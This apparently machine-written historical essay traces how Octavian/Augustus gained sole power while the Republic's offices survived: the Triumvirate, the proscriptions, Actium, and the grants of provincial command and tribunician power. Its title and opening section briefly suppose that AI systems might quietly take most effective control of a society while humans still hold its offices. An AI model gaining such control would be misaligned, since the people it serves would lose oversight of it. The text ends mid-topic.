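# The Augustan Settlement: How One Man Took Power While the Republic's Forms Survived, and Whether an AI Takeover Could Be as Hard to Date

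## The Roman Republic and Octavian's rise to sole control

Augustus (63 BC – AD 14), born Gaius Octavius, was the first Roman emperor. Modern historians call him Octavian for the years before January 27 BC, when the Senate gave him the name Augustus. Ancient writers usually call him Caesar, after Julius Caesar, the great-uncle who adopted him by will. From 28 BC until his death he ruled Rome while citizens still elected consuls, the Senate still met, and formal votes conferred each of his powers. Historians call these arrangements the Augustan settlement. They call the system of one-man rule that grew out of them the Principate, from *princeps* ("first man"), a term Augustus used to describe himself that was never an office.

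Octavian displaced the Republic, a system of annually elected magistrates, a Senate and voting assemblies. It is traditionally dated from 509 BC, when the Romans drove out their last king. The Latin *res publica* is a looser term for the public business or the commonwealth. Romans used it before and after Augustus, so its presence in a text does not show that the Republic still existed. Historians have not settled exactly when the Republic ended. A similar modern question is whether AI systems could come to hold most of the effective control over a society while humans still filled all its offices, and whether anyone could then name the day that happened.

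### How the Republic shared out power

Rome had no written constitution. Custom and individual laws divided power among the magistrates, the Senate and the people, and none of them could do much for long without the other two.

Two consuls, elected for one year, headed the Republic. They held *imperium*, the legal power to command, above all over troops. In the city they summoned the Senate and the assemblies and put proposals to them; on campaign they levied soldiers, punished them and drew on public money. Melissa Lane (2026), in *The Death of the Roman Republic*, calls the one-year term the key move in replacing the kings. When their year was up, consuls became private citizens and had to account for what they had done. As a second safeguard, each consul had an equal colleague who could obstruct him. Custom required the two to share even the symbols of office, the bundles of rods that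 attendants carried in front of a magistrate. Cassius Dio, in his *Roman History*, reports that in 28 BC Octavian followed this custom by handing a set of rods to his fellow consul Agrippa, but adds that he does not know whether Octavian ever did so again.

The ten tribunes of the plebs also served one-year terms. They commanded no armies, but any one of them could veto another magistrate's act, block a Senate decision, or stop the Senate from meeting. Tribunes could also call the people together and propose laws, and for much of the Republic they proposed most laws.

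The Senate consisted of former magistrates. Formally it only gave advice, but a consul with one year in office seldom defied several hundred men who had held office before him and would judge him afterwards. It also controlled the treasury. Treasury officials needed a senatorial decree for every payment except those to the consuls, and an army in the field depended on the Senate for its grain, clothing and pay. The Senate also decided whether to replace a commander at the end of his year or keep him on. A consul who was kept on became a proconsul and retained his power of command.

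Citizens voting in assemblies elected the magistrates, passed the laws and decided on war and peace. The system fell short of modern democracy because voters could only accept or reject what a magistrate put to them, they had to vote in person in Rome, and the assembly that chose the consuls grouped them by wealth so that the votes of the rich counted for more.

In an emergency, a consul could appoint a dictator, who was supposed to finish his task and resign within six months. The general Sulla broke this limit in 82 BC by taking the dictatorship with no fixed end. Julius Caesar, who had led his army into Italy and won a civil war, became dictator in perpetuity early in 44 BC, and a group of senators stabbed him to death on 15 March. Both careers exposed a weakness in the Republic's system, which assumed that a commander needed the Senate's money and that his soldiers would go home when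 told. Soldiers who expected pay and land from their general had little reason to obey the Senate.

### The witnesses

What followed is known mainly from six writers, including Octavian himself, later called Augustus. He completed the *Res Gestae*, an account of his own deeds, at seventy-five, and his successors had it inscribed in public after his death in AD 14. In it he names none of his Roman enemies and presents every step as a service to the state. Velleius Paterculus, an officer under Augustus' successor Tiberius, finished his history around AD 30 and was openly loyal to the regime throughout it. Tacitus, in the *Annals*, written early in the second century, promises a history "without either bitterness or partiality"; he had held office under the tyrannical emperor Domitian, and he writes about emperors with obvious irony. Suetonius, a biographer of the same generation who was fond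 of anecdotes, had read Antony's letters and was close enough to the court to give the emperor Hadrian a statuette of Augustus as a boy. Appian, a Greek born in Alexandria about AD 95, wrote the fullest account of the civil wars of the 40s.

The last source is Cassius Dio, who wrote in Greek in the early third century, after more than two hundred years of emperors. Historians depend on him because his is the only major narrative of Augustus' reign. But Alison Cooley, in *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, warns that Dio's own period influenced his view and that he wanted to present Augustus as a model ruler. His reports of what people secretly intended deserve more suspicion than his reports of votes and battles.

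### The march on Rome

Octavian was eighteen when Caesar died. He later wrote, as Augustus, that at nineteen he raised an army "on my own initiative and at my own expense" and freed the state from the tyranny of a faction, by which he meant Mark Antony, Caesar's former lieutenant. Nobody had authorised the army, but the Senate wanted troops to use against Antony and made it lawful afterwards by giving Octavian a seat, a rank and imperium, the legal power to command.

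In the spring of 43 BC the Senate's forces beat Antony at Mutina in northern Italy, but both consuls died in the campaign. The Senate voted a triumph to Decimus Brutus, one of Caesar's assassins, and paid little attention to Octavian. Octavian now wanted one of the vacant consulships, more than twenty years before the normal age, and sent soldiers to ask for it. According to Suetonius's *The Life of Augustus*, when the senators hesitated, a centurion named Cornelius threw back his cloak, showed the hilt of his sword and said that it would make Octavian consul if they did not.

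Octavian then led eight legions across the Rubicon. Appian's *Civil Wars* points out that Caesar had crossed the same river at the start of his own war. The senators tried sending the soldiers money. They voted Octavian the consulship, then changed their minds, ordered him to stay a hundred miles from Rome and put a garrison on the Janiculum hill. The garrison joined him when he reached the suburbs. Both consuls were dead and many patrician magistrates were out of town, so nobody could arrange a regular election in time. The Romans instead chose two men to act as consuls solely to hold the vote. Octavian stayed away from the assembly while it elected him consul, so that he would not appear to be forcing anyone.

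Ancient writers disagree about when Octavian became consul. According to Horace White, Appian's translator, one tradition puts the consulship in August, the month later named after Augustus, while Velleius has Octavian entering office on 22 September, the day before his twentieth birthday. The dates are only weeks apart, and nobody disputes what happened.

The new consul immediately passed a law to try Caesar's killers. The court convicted them in their absence, along with men who had not been in Rome at the time of the murder. Some jurors voted out of respect for the law and others out of fear of the army outside. One senator, Silicius Corona, openly voted to acquit Marcus Brutus. He survived at first but later died in the purge described below. More than fifty years later, Augustus wrote that he had driven his father's murderers into exile "by due process of law", which was true in a narrow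 sense.

### The Triumvirate and the proscriptions

Octavian chose to ally with Antony rather than fight him for the Senate. In the autumn of 43 BC he met Antony and Marcus Lepidus, another of Caesar's generals, on a small river island in northern Italy, with legions drawn up on the banks. Appian reports that they talked for two days and agreed to create a new five-year magistracy for themselves, with the power of consuls. They would also name the yearly magistrates for all five years in advance, share out the western provinces and reward their troops with the land and houses of eighteen Italian cities. They avoided the title of dictator. Appian thinks this may have been because Antony had abolished it the year before.

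Octavian, Antony and Lepidus entered Rome on three successive days, each with a legion and a guard. On 27 November a tribune, Publius Titius, put the proposal to an assembly surrounded by armed men, and the people passed it without the usual interval for discussion. The law made the three men a board "for setting the commonwealth in order", known as the Triumvirate. Their edicts bound everyone, and they could put citizens to death without appeal. The assembly had used its undoubted right to make laws to give up annual terms and the free choice of magistrates, and the colleagues who might have blocked one another had agreed beforehand not to.

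The killing started before the vote, when the three sent men ahead to murder twelve or seventeen prominent opponents, including Cicero, the Republic's most famous orator. On the night of the vote they posted a list of 130 more names, then another 150, and kept adding. This was proscription, a procedure Sulla had invented, in which the authorities published people's names and anyone could kill them for a reward. The edict, which Appian translates, offered a free man 25,000 Attic drachmas for a head, and a slave 10,000 along with his freedom and his master's citizen rights. The triumvirs also promised to keep the killers' names out of the records. By Appian's count they condemned about 300 senators and 2,000 knights, the wealthy order below the Senate. The victims included enemies, friends of enemies, and people targeted for their villas because the triumvirs were short of money.

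Over the next seven years the number of contenders fell. Brutus and Cassius, the leading assassins, were defeated at Philippi in Greece in 42 BC and killed themselves. Tacitus wrote that after this "there was no longer any army of the Republic". In 36 BC Octavian's forces defeated Sextus Pompey, who had held Sicily and was the son of Caesar's old rival. The same year Octavian took Lepidus' troops and territory and forced him out of the Triumvirate. That left Octavian in the west and Antony in the east, where he ruled in partnership with Cleopatra, queen of Egypt.

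### The oath, Actium and Egypt

By 32 BC Octavian's legal position was shaky. He later wrote, as Augustus, that he had been triumvir "for ten years in succession", which on the simplest count takes him to the end of 33. Lane notes that it is unclear when or how the Triumvirate was understood to have ended. Both consuls of 32 supported Antony. According to Cassius Dio, one of them attacked Octavian in the Senate on the first day of the year and would have moved measures against him if a tribune had not used the office's traditional power to block them.

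Octavian then returned to the Senate with a guard of soldiers and of friends carrying hidden daggers, sat down with the consuls and denounced Antony. No one answered him. Both consuls slipped out of the city and went to Antony, and many senators followed. Octavian next seized Antony's will and read it aloud, first to the Senate and then to the assembly. The seizure was illegal, but Antony had asked in the will to be buried in Alexandria beside Cleopatra and had left enormous gifts to her children, and the public was too angry about that to mind how Octavian had obtained it. The Romans stripped Antony of the consulship he was due to hold in 31 but declared war only on Cleopatra.

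Octavian had an oath of allegiance in place of a clear office. Augustus writes that "the whole of Italy voluntarily took oath of allegiance to me" and demanded him as leader in the war, and that the western provinces swore as well. "Voluntarily" is hard to accept as it stands. Cassius Dio says that Octavian won over the colonies of Antony's veterans partly by favours and partly by frightening them, and that he taxed freeborn landholders a quarter of a year's income and rich freedmen an eighth of their property, which set off riots that troops had to put down. Yet Augustus also counts more than 700 senators who served on his side. Even if he inflated the figure, it suggests a good deal of real support among the governing class.

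Antony swore an oath of his own to his soldiers that within two months of victory he would give up his office and return full authority to the Senate and people. His advisers persuaded him to extend this to six months. Dio did not believe the promise, and he may well be right. Even so, the promise suggests that in 32 BC a Roman audience could still think of the Republic as suspended, and that a winner might restore it.

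The fleets met off Actium, on the west coast of Greece, on 2 September 31 BC. Antony and Cleopatra broke away and fled to Egypt, and most of their army surrendered without a fight. Cassius Dio, who says he does not usually give the dates of battles, gives this one because Octavian "now for the first time held all the power alone", and he thinks the years of the reign should count from that day. Alexandria fell the following August. Antony and Cleopatra killed themselves, and Octavian put to death Antony's elder son and Caesarion, Cleopatra's son by Julius Caesar. Rome annexed Egypt and took its treasure.

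Rome celebrated Octavian's victory openly. The Senate declared the day of Alexandria's capture a lucky one and told the Alexandrians to number their years from it. In January 29 BC it closed the gates of the temple of Janus, the traditional sign that Rome was at peace, though fighting continued in Gaul and Spain. That August Octavian celebrated three days of triumphs, and the procession included an effigy of the dead Cleopatra on a couch.

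### A clear winner and no agreed date

Any Roman watching that procession knew who had won the war and when, but no single day marks the end of the Republic. Lane writes that most scholars place the decisive change under Augustus, but they disagree on whether it came with the settlement of 28–27 BC, with that of 23 BC or at some other point. Others think the Republic had already ended in the 40s BC.

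Cassius Dio dates Octavian's sole power to a single September day. He opens his account of the year before Actium by saying that the Romans had already lost their popular government but had not yet become a monarchy in the strict sense, and he gives no day for that loss. Augustus, however, says that he transferred the commonwealth from his own control to the Senate and people once the civil wars were over. If that was true, the Republic outlived Actium. It was long gone by the time Augustus died, as Erich Gruen observes in *Augustus and the Making of the Principate* (2007), although there had been consuls in every one of the forty-four years between Actium and his death.

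## How old offices were turned into permanent legal power

At the start of 28 BC, Octavian was consul for the sixth time, but the consulship accounted for only part of his power. The Triumvirate had expired some years before. By his own account he had power over everything, and the only basis he gave was "universal consent", which was not an office under Roman law. Over the next twenty-six years he replaced this vague supremacy with a series of powers and honours, nearly all of which the Senate or the people voted to him one at a time.

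### 28 BC: the triumviral acts annulled

For most of the year Octavian behaved as a consul was supposed to. He shared the office with Agrippa, his leading general, and at the end of the year he took the customary oath of good conduct. They also held a census and revised the membership of the Senate. Censors, a separate pair of magistrates, normally did this work, but according to Győri's *Settlement of 28-27 BC*, a collection of translated sources, Octavian and Agrippa did it as consuls with a censor's power.

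Octavian then issued an edict declaring that all the "illegal and unjust" rulings of the Triumvirate would be void after 31 December. He gave up the legal force of his earlier orders but kept the consulship and his armies. Tacitus remarks that he annulled the rulings only once he was "secure in his power". Győri leaves open whether he issued the edict as consul or with whatever remained of his triumviral power. If he used the triumviral power, he was cancelling an emergency office's rulings with that office's own authority.

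A gold coin of the same year advertised the change. One side shows Octavian's head in a wreath and gives his title as consul for the sixth time, which dates the coin. The other shows him in a toga, sitting on a magistrate's chair and holding up a scroll, with a box of scrolls at his feet. According to the Latin inscription, he restored the laws and rights of the Roman people.

The coin's date helps to settle a disagreement between the sources. Cassius Dio builds his account around a single Senate meeting in January 27 BC. Augustus wrote that he transferred the commonwealth "in my sixth and seventh consulships", meaning in stages during 28 and 27. The coin supports Augustus's account because it shows that he was already announcing a restoration before the meeting. It is weaker evidence of what he actually restored, since the people who struck it worked for him.

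### January 27 BC: provinces for ten years

At the start of his seventh consulship, Octavian prepared his friends and then told the Senate that he was resigning all his powers. In Cassius Dio's version, which Győri summarises, the senators forced him to take them back, and he agreed to take only some. He returned the weaker provinces to the Senate, saying that they were peaceful. He kept the stronger ones, where most of the legions were, saying that hostile neighbours or the inhabitants themselves might start a war there. He refused to govern even these permanently and accepted a ten-year term. The Senate and the people ratified the arrangement.

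Dio was sure that Octavian had staged the scene. Even if he had, it brought a real legal change, because from then on he held only certain provinces, for a fixed term. Proconsuls governed the provinces he had returned, each for a year or two. Octavian governed his own provinces through senators he appointed as deputies.

Octavian needed no new office to govern the provinces assigned to him in January 27 BC. He was still consul, and a consul's imperium gave him full power in those provinces, including military power. This is the current view, according to Jerzy Żelazowski's review of *Cura et tutela* (2014), Alberto Dalla Rosa's study of how emperors came to control the provinces they did not govern. Żelazowski also asks whether Octavian's position was so different from that of Julius Caesar in 59 BC or Pompey in 55 BC, who were each consul when they received provinces for a term of years.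 Formally it was not very different, but Octavian remained consul every year until 23 BC, which Caesar and Pompey had not done after receiving their provinces.

The honours followed within days. A calendar from Praeneste records that on 13 January the Senate voted an oak wreath for the door of Octavian's house because he had restored something to the Roman people. The stone is broken where it named what he had restored. Most scholars fill the gap with *res publica*, according to the web essay *Restoration of the Republic in 27 BC*. The poet Ovid, writing about the same day, says that the provinces were returned to the people.

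On 16 January he received the name Augustus, which carried no powers. According to Cassius Dio, he had badly wanted to be called Romulus, after Rome's founder and first king, but dropped the idea when he saw that people suspected him of wanting to be king himself. The senator Munatius Plancus instead proposed "Augustus", a word Romans used for consecrated places. Dio took the name to mean that its holder was more than human.

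### 23 BC: the consulship resigned

By 23 BC, Augustus had been consul for nine years in a row. This broke the custom of rotation and left other ambitious senators only one consulship a year to compete for. That year he fell seriously ill. Suetonius says that he considered restoring the Republic, and that he summoned the senators and magistrates to his home and reported to them on the empire's condition, but then changed his mind.

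When Augustus recovered, he went to the Alban Mount, outside Rome, and resigned the consulship there so that nobody in the city could stop him. Cassius Dio reports that Augustus wanted as many men as possible to have a turn at the office. His chosen replacement was Lucius Sestius, who had fought for Brutus and still kept portraits of him and gave speeches praising him.

In compensation, the Senate voted him the powers of a tribune for life, including the veto. He never took the title of tribune, since the office was legally closed to patricians like him. The Senate also let him put one item of business to any of its meetings, even when he was not consul. He kept his power over the provinces as a proconsul. Proconsuls normally lost their command when they crossed the *pomerium*, the sacred boundary of the city, but Augustus would keep his. He would also outrank the governor of every province.

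In the English translation, Dio says that Augustus received this proconsular power "for life", but the Senate went on renewing his provincial command every five or ten years. Clemens Koehn (2010), in *Pompeius, Cassius und Augustus. Bemerkungen zum imperium maius*, argues that the Greek words mean something closer to "continuously and once for all", and that Dio explains them in the rest of the sentence, where he says that the command did not lapse at the city boundary and that it outranked the governors everywhere. On this reading, the Senate changed the terms of Augustus's existing command in 23 BC rather than giving him a second one, and the ten-year limit still applied.

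Ordinary Romans seem to have hardly noticed the tribunician power, although Tacitus later called it the title of the highest position in the state and Augustus numbered the years of his rule by it. The article *Summi fastigii vocabulum* points out that nobody knows the exact date of the law that conferred it. People did notice that Augustus was no longer consul, and they spent the next five years trying to elect him again.

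Why Augustus resigned when he did is uncertain. Lane places the changes in the aftermath of a conspiracy involving a senator called Murena, but Cassius Dio records that plot under the following year. Koehn therefore argues that nobody can prove the plot caused the resignation, and that the plot was more likely a reaction to the new arrangements. Dio himself attributes the resignation to the shortage of consulships, which would explain it even if there had been no plot.

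### Offices refused, powers accepted

The following year brought a flood, an epidemic and a famine. Many Romans blamed them on Augustus not being consul. Cassius Dio describes a crowd that shut the senators in their meeting house and threatened to burn it down unless they voted to make Augustus dictator. The crowd then brought him a dictator's twenty-four bundles of rods and begged him to accept the office and take charge of the grain supply "as Pompey had once done".

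In 22 BC Augustus took charge of Rome's grain supply but refused the dictatorship, tearing his clothes as he did so. He also declined to become censor for life, appointed two other men as censors, and then did many of their duties himself. Dio thought the refusals were shrewd, since Augustus already had more power than a dictator and the title would only have made people hate him. His enemies would certainly have remembered that Julius Caesar was assassinated after being made dictator for life. In the same year Augustus gave back two of his provinces, Cyprus and southern Gaul, because they no longer needed his troops.

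The step taken in 19 BC is the hardest to reconstruct. Augustus had been in the east for about three years, and the elections in his absence had led to riots and murders. According to Dio, he returned and accepted the supervision of morals for five years, a censor's authority for the same period and a consul's authority for life. He could now have twelve attendants with rods wherever he went and sit between the two consuls of the year.

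Augustus gives a different account in the *Res Gestae*. He mentions the supervision of laws and morals but says that he accepted no office contrary to ancestral custom and used his tribunician power to do what the Senate wanted. He does not mention receiving a consul's power for life, and the essay *Constitutional Settlement of 19 BC* observes that such a grant would seem to have broken with custom. Some historians believe that he received the full power, while others think that he received only the rods and the chair. Neither account settles the question, because Augustus had a motive to leave out a grant that looked bad, and Dio may have turned a grant of symbols into a grant of power. In either case, Romans would now see Augustus seated with the consuls, four years after he had resigned the consulship.

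Augustus became chief priest only in 12 BC. The office was held for life, and Lepidus, whom he had expelled from the Triumvirate in 36, still held it. People often urged Augustus to take it from him. He refused to do so while Lepidus lived, although he hated the man and made him travel to Rome for Senate meetings so that others could jeer at him. When Augustus threatened to punish a senator, Antistius Labeo, for nominating Lepidus to the Senate, Labeo asked what harm there was in keeping a man whom Augustus himself allowed to be high priest. Augustus let the matter drop. After Lepidus died, he took the priesthood in the ordinary way, and it was the most conventional of his later acquisitions because it was a single office with its traditional term.

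In 2 BC the Senate, the knights and the whole people called Augustus "father of the country". The title was another honour without powers, and he ended the *Res Gestae* with it.

### How ten years became forty

The provincial command of 27 BC never lapsed. Cassius Dio lists the terms, and historians usually date them as follows.

| Voted | Length | Due to end |
|---|---|---|
| 27 BC | ten years | 18 BC |
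| 18 BC | five years | 13 BC |
| 13 BC | five years | 8 BC |
| 8 BC | ten years | AD 3 |
| AD 3 | ten years | AD 13 |
| AD 13 | ten years | AD 23 |

Augustus died in August of AD 14, about a year into the last term. He was seventy-four or seventy-five when he received it.

The renewal of 18 BC shows how the process worked. According to Cassius Dio, Augustus said that five years would be enough, but he soon obtained another five, completing a second decade. Dio's list of the renewals says that others voted Augustus the extra years, while his narrative of 18 BC says that Augustus added them himself. By then the difference may have mattered little in practice. In the same year Augustus gave Agrippa the tribunician power for five years, so a power Augustus had received as a personal privilege could now go to a second man of his choosing.

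John Rich's study *Making the Emergency Permanent* (2012) centres on these renewals. In the passage that Lane quotes, Rich says the central feature of the reign was the provincial command's change "from a limited-term emergency provision" into a permanent part of the regime. The Triumvirate had also begun as an emergency measure, and Augustus declared that emergency over in 28 and 27 BC. But he justified his new command by pointing to disorder in the provinces, and there was always some disorder there, so each time the term ran out he could show that there was still work to do.

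The argument explains the fixed terms, which would have been pointless if everyone had accepted Augustus as ruler for life from the start. It also fits the return of Cyprus and southern Gaul, because if he claimed to govern provinces only while they were dangerous, he had to hand some back once they were quiet. But the provinces he gave up did not need an army, and he kept the armies. There is also no sign that the Senate ever debated letting his command expire. A renewal vote limits a ruler only if the voters can refuse, and it is hard to think of anyone who would have proposed refusing by 18 BC.

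Dio writes that Augustus took the supervision of morals "for limited periods, as he did the monarchy". Later emperors received their powers for life at the outset, but Dio reports that they still held a celebration every ten years, as if renewing those powers, and that they did so even in his own day, more than two centuries after the first vote.

### What Pompey had, and what was new

Special commands were familiar in late Republican politics. They arose, as Koehn explains, because wars grew too large for the usual way of dividing command. The Romans assigned each commander a *provincia*, a defined area in which to fight, and kept men of equal rank apart by giving them different areas. If two consuls did campaign together, they commanded on alternate days. By the first century BC, however, an army might have to cross several provinces, each with its own governor.

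In 67 BC a law gave Pompey a command against the Mediterranean pirates that reached fifty miles inland in every province. Velleius Paterculus says that his power there was equal to the governors'. Tacitus, Plutarch, Appian and Cassius Dio describe it as superior, and Koehn thinks they are right, because a commander whom any governor could obstruct would have been of little use. When the Romans sent Pompey to fight Mithridates, the king of Pontus, in 66 BC, they took the simpler course of giving him all the provinces around the war zone. Koehn suspects they wanted to avoid more quarrels between commanders. In 57 BC Pompey took charge of Rome's grain supply, but a proposal to make him superior to the governors for that task failed.

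The power that did most to raise Augustus above the other governors was imperium greater than theirs, and its clearest precedent was a command given to Cassius, one of the assassins of Augustus's adoptive father, Caesar. In February 43 BC Cicero proposed giving Cassius Syria, the armies there, and the right to requisition ships, sailors and money in four provinces. In any province Cassius entered for the war, his imperium was to be greater than the governor's. The Senate rejected the motion, but Cassius later received a command of this kind.

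Pompey and Cassius were each given a command against a particular enemy or for a particular task, and Cassius outranked a governor only where he was present. Augustus' command after 23 BC, if Dio describes it correctly, had no such conditions. Koehn concludes that commanders had outranked governors before, but never to this extent, since Augustus could exercise his superior authority at all times, over every province, without leaving Rome.

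Almost everything else that Augustus held also had a precedent, which must have made it harder for senators to object to any single grant of power. Julius Caesar and Pompey had received provinces for several years while consul. Pompey had managed the grain supply. In 48 BC Caesar had acquired the authority of a tribune, "practically for life" in Cassius Dio's words, along with the right to sit on the tribunes' benches.

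Augustus separated the powers of an office from the office itself. The Republic had very few rules that directly limited what a consul or tribune could do. It mainly restrained officeholders through short terms, equal colleagues and accountability after they left office. Because these restraints belonged to the office, Augustus could take the powers without most of the restraints. He had a tribune's veto for life, and he had a colleague in that power only when he asked the Senate for one, which by his own count he did five times.

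Augustus completed the change by combining the powers of two offices that the Republic had relied on keeping separate. A proconsul commanded soldiers but lost his command when he entered the city, while a tribune could block the government at Rome but had no soldiers. After 23 BC Augustus held both sets of powers. An exemption let him keep his proconsular command when he crossed the pomerium, the city's sacred boundary, which removed the last formal separation between them.

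No one voted to create an emperor. Alison Cooley (2019), in *From the Augustan Principate to the Invention of the Age of Augustus*, looks for alternatives to the usual picture of Augustus as the founder of a new constitution. The legal record supports her at least in that it consists of separate grants to a named individual, spread over decades, rather than a single law.

### The dispute over "superior" command

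Historians still argue about whether Augustus's authority became superior to that of the other governors in 23 BC. Theodor Mommsen, whose nineteenth-century work on Roman public law long shaped the field, thought it did. He held that the whole Principate had two legal bases, the tribunician power and a superior proconsular command, which modern historians call *imperium maius*. His evidence for the command was Cassius Dio's passage about 23 BC.

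Koehn answers several objections to this view. Jochen Bleicken, who later changed his mind, argued that the Romans ranked one office above another but never ranked two holders of the same office, so one proconsul could not legally outrank another. He added that such a grant would have openly established monarchy in law and made the rest of Augustus' careful arrangements pointless. Koehn replies that equality between colleagues was a rule of civil government that the Romans had always been willing to suspend in war.

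Other critics rely on documents discovered since Mommsen's time. A papyrus published in 1970 preserves part of Augustus' funeral speech for Agrippa, who died in 12 BC. In it, Augustus says that nobody had greater power than Agrippa in any province to which the commonwealth sent him. Several scholars take this to mean that Agrippa was only the governors' equal, and infer that Augustus was too. But the statement would also be true if Agrippa had outranked every governor, and a funeral speech is a poor source of exact legal language.

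The second document is a Senate decree about Gnaeus Calpurnius Piso, who was accused of murdering Germanicus, the nephew of Augustus' successor Tiberius. Experts reconstructed 176 lines of it from pieces of a bronze copy that began to appear on the Spanish antiquities market around 1990. In the decree, the Senate recalls that Germanicus went east in AD 17 with an imperium greater than that of the proconsul in any province he entered, while Tiberius' imperium was greater than Germanicus' in every respect. This is the earliest surviving official text to use the phrase "greater imperium". It proves that commands were ranked this way under Tiberius, three years after Augustus' death, but it doesn't show whether they already were in 23 BC.

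Augustus certainly intervened in provinces that he did not govern. Cyrene, in modern Libya, had its own proconsul, but a marble slab from the city carries edicts of 7–6 BC in which Augustus laid down how Greeks and Romans there should choose their courts and juries. We cannot tell from the edicts which power he used.

According to Żelazowski, Dalla Rosa explains such cases without assuming that Augustus held any general superiority. He thinks that the Senate or the assembly gave Augustus specific tasks, which allowed him to act outside his own provinces. For his eastern journey of 22–19 BC, Augustus received a commission to put the affairs of the provinces in order. It set him above the governors along his route in practice, and probably expired when he came home. Similar commissions followed for his later journey in the west and for Agrippa in the east. During the military crisis of AD 6–8,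 Augustus received one that covered the whole empire, and he seems to have kept it until he died. On this view, imperium maius emerged at the end of a long process, and Dio dated it to the beginning because he knew only its final form.

Koehn answers that the eastern journey cannot explain the vote of 23 BC. Augustus left a year later, and a command of the old type, valid wherever he was, would have been enough for the journey. But he had ceased to be consul in 23. As consul he could send instructions to every governor, and the Senate had confirmed this in 27 BC by letting him issue written orders to all of them as they left Rome. Once he was only a proconsul, his fellow proconsuls could have ignored his instructions. Superior authority that he could exercise from Rome would have filled that gap.

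Koehn better explains why Augustus would have wanted such a power in 23 BC, but his case depends heavily on the wording of one Greek sentence by Dio, who wrote some 240 years later. Close reading of it can establish only what Dio meant. Dalla Rosa's version better fits the way Augustus acquired nearly everything else. Augustus outranked every governor in law from the summer of 23 BC if Koehn is right, but did so permanently only from about AD 6, almost thirty years later, if Dalla Rosa is. No ancient writer describes a crisis or protest that would help to choose between the dates. The governors had quite possibly been obeying him all along without needing to ask about his legal rank.

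### Did defining the powers limit them?

David Stockton, in *Primus and Murena* (1965), took a kinder view of the early settlement than Dio did. In the passages that Lane quotes, he argues that the arrangements of 28–27 BC secured Augustus' supremacy with very little formal disturbance of the constitution, and that "by the mere act of defining his powers, Augustus necessarily delimited them". Octavian's powers had no defined limits before 28 BC, but after January 27 BC they were limited at least on paper, because other men governed Macedonia and his own command had an end date.

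A trial that Cassius Dio places in 22 BC suggests that some Romans took these limits seriously. Marcus Primus stood trial for making war on the Odrysae, a neighbouring people, while he was governor of Macedonia, one of the provinces that Augustus did not govern. Primus said at one point that Augustus had approved the war and at another that Marcellus, Augustus' nephew, had. Augustus came to court uninvited and denied it. Murena, who was defending Primus, asked him what he was doing there and who had summoned him, and Augustus, according to Dio, replied, "The public weal."

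Murena's question was a good one, because if the provinces were really divided, Augustus had no obvious authority to order a war in Macedonia. Primus' defence embarrassed him, and a fair number of jurors voted to acquit. Yet the affair also shows how a limit on Augustus' power could weaken. He had appealed to the public interest, which was not a legal power, and those who approved responded by giving him the further right to summon the Senate whenever he pleased. Soon afterwards Murena was accused of joining the plot against Augustus. Dio did not know whether the charge was true. The court convicted Murena in his absence, and he was killed.

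Stockton thought the arrangements of 23 BC were far less republican than those of 27. Augustus now had a tribune's powers without being tribune, selected powers of a consul without being consul, and authority over all the governors without being dictator. Stockton stressed that Augustus received each of them "by due legal process". Lane connects this with what the legal scholar Kim Scheppele calls "autocratic legalism", in which modern autocrats use constitutional methods to take a constitution apart. The parallel is useful, but Scheppele's autocrats use the law to gain control, while Augustus had already won it in a civil war. The law made his control durable and let him share it with Agrippa and later with Tiberius.

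A law passed when Vespasian became emperor, after the civil wars of AD 69, raises a more serious difficulty for Stockton. It listed Vespasian's powers, and part of it survives on bronze. One clause, which Győri includes among the sources for the settlement, gives him the right to do whatever he judges to be in the interest of the state, in matters divine and human, public and private. According to the clause, Augustus, Tiberius and Claudius had the same right. If that is accurate, Augustus acquired an unlimited power at some point in his reign, which made his other, carefully listed powers almost unnecessary. But the men who drafted the law had a strong motive to invent a respectable precedent for what they were granting, and neither Augustus nor Dio mentions any vote that fits it.

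## Control of the armies and the money

*Dio's Rome, Volume 4*, an English translation of Dio's history, describes how Augustus arranged the provinces in 27 BC, then adds that he was going to control all of them for good anyway, "because he commanded the soldiers and was master of the money". On this view, the legal powers mattered much less than the army and the funds. Dio may have read the position of later emperors back into 27 BC. He was nearly right about the soldiers, though it took Augustus some thirty years to make the claim true. His claim about the money is harder to judge, because he could not tell the ruler's funds from the state's.

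### Where the legions were

A legion was a unit of about five thousand Roman citizens. After Actium, Octavian had far more legions than he could afford, so he disbanded many. Syme (1933), in *Some Notes on the Legions Under Augustus*, accepts estimates of 26 or 27 legions at the start of the Principate and 28 by 15 BC. A papyrus of 8 BC mentions a legion numbered XXII, so the lower numbers in the series must have been in use by then. This is evidence against Mommsen's belief that Augustus raised eight new legions all at once during a Balkan revolt in AD 6.

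Syme divides the early forces into nine armies: two in Spain, two in Gaul, and one each in Syria, Egypt, Illyricum (the eastern side of the Adriatic), Macedonia and Africa. Augustus did not appoint the commanders of all nine. In 27 BC the legions in Macedonia, Africa and probably Illyricum were under proconsuls, whom the Senate sent out after drawing lots. Dio, however, says that Augustus split the provinces so that he alone would have soldiers and the senators would be unarmed. Marcus Primus led the Macedonian army against the Odrysae before his trial. The German scholar Emil Ritterling thought that Augustus had put his own deputies in charge of the Illyrian and Macedonian troops from the start, but Syme finds hardly any trace of them.

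The exceptions disappeared one at a time. Illyricum passed to Augustus in 11 BC. One of his deputies took over the Macedonian legions in about AD 4, though Syme puts a question mark beside that date. The proconsul of Africa kept a legion until the reign of Caligula, a generation after Augustus' death.

In AD 9 German tribes destroyed three legions under Quinctilius Varus. Ancient estimates of the number left are 23 or 25, and most historians accept 25. The nearest full survey is the one Tacitus gives for AD 23, when a legion from the Danube was on loan to Africa. With that legion back in its usual place, the army of AD 14 looked like this:

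| Region | Legions in AD 14 |
|---|---|
| Rhine frontier | 8 |
| Spain | 3 |
| Pannonia (middle Danube) | 3 |
| Dalmatia | 2 |
| Moesia (lower Danube) | 2 |
| Syria | 4 |
| Egypt | 2 |
| Africa | 1 |

Augustus had chosen the commanders of 24 of these 25 legions. His governors served for as long as he pleased, and they wore military dress and a sword, which showed that they could execute a soldier. Dio says that proconsuls wore civilian dress and no sword, but this can hardly have been true of a proconsul commanding the legions of Macedonia in the 20s BC. Dio is probably describing a later period, when almost no proconsul had troops.

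### The oath and the Guard

Soldiers swore an oath to their commander, and under the Republic a man might swear to one general and then, in the next war, to that general's rival. Augustus says that about 500,000 Roman citizens took the military oath to him during his career, and that he settled more than 300,000 of them in colonies or sent them home after their service, with land or money. A soldier could now serve his full term on the Rhine under five or six governors and still depend on Augustus throughout for his discharge and reward.

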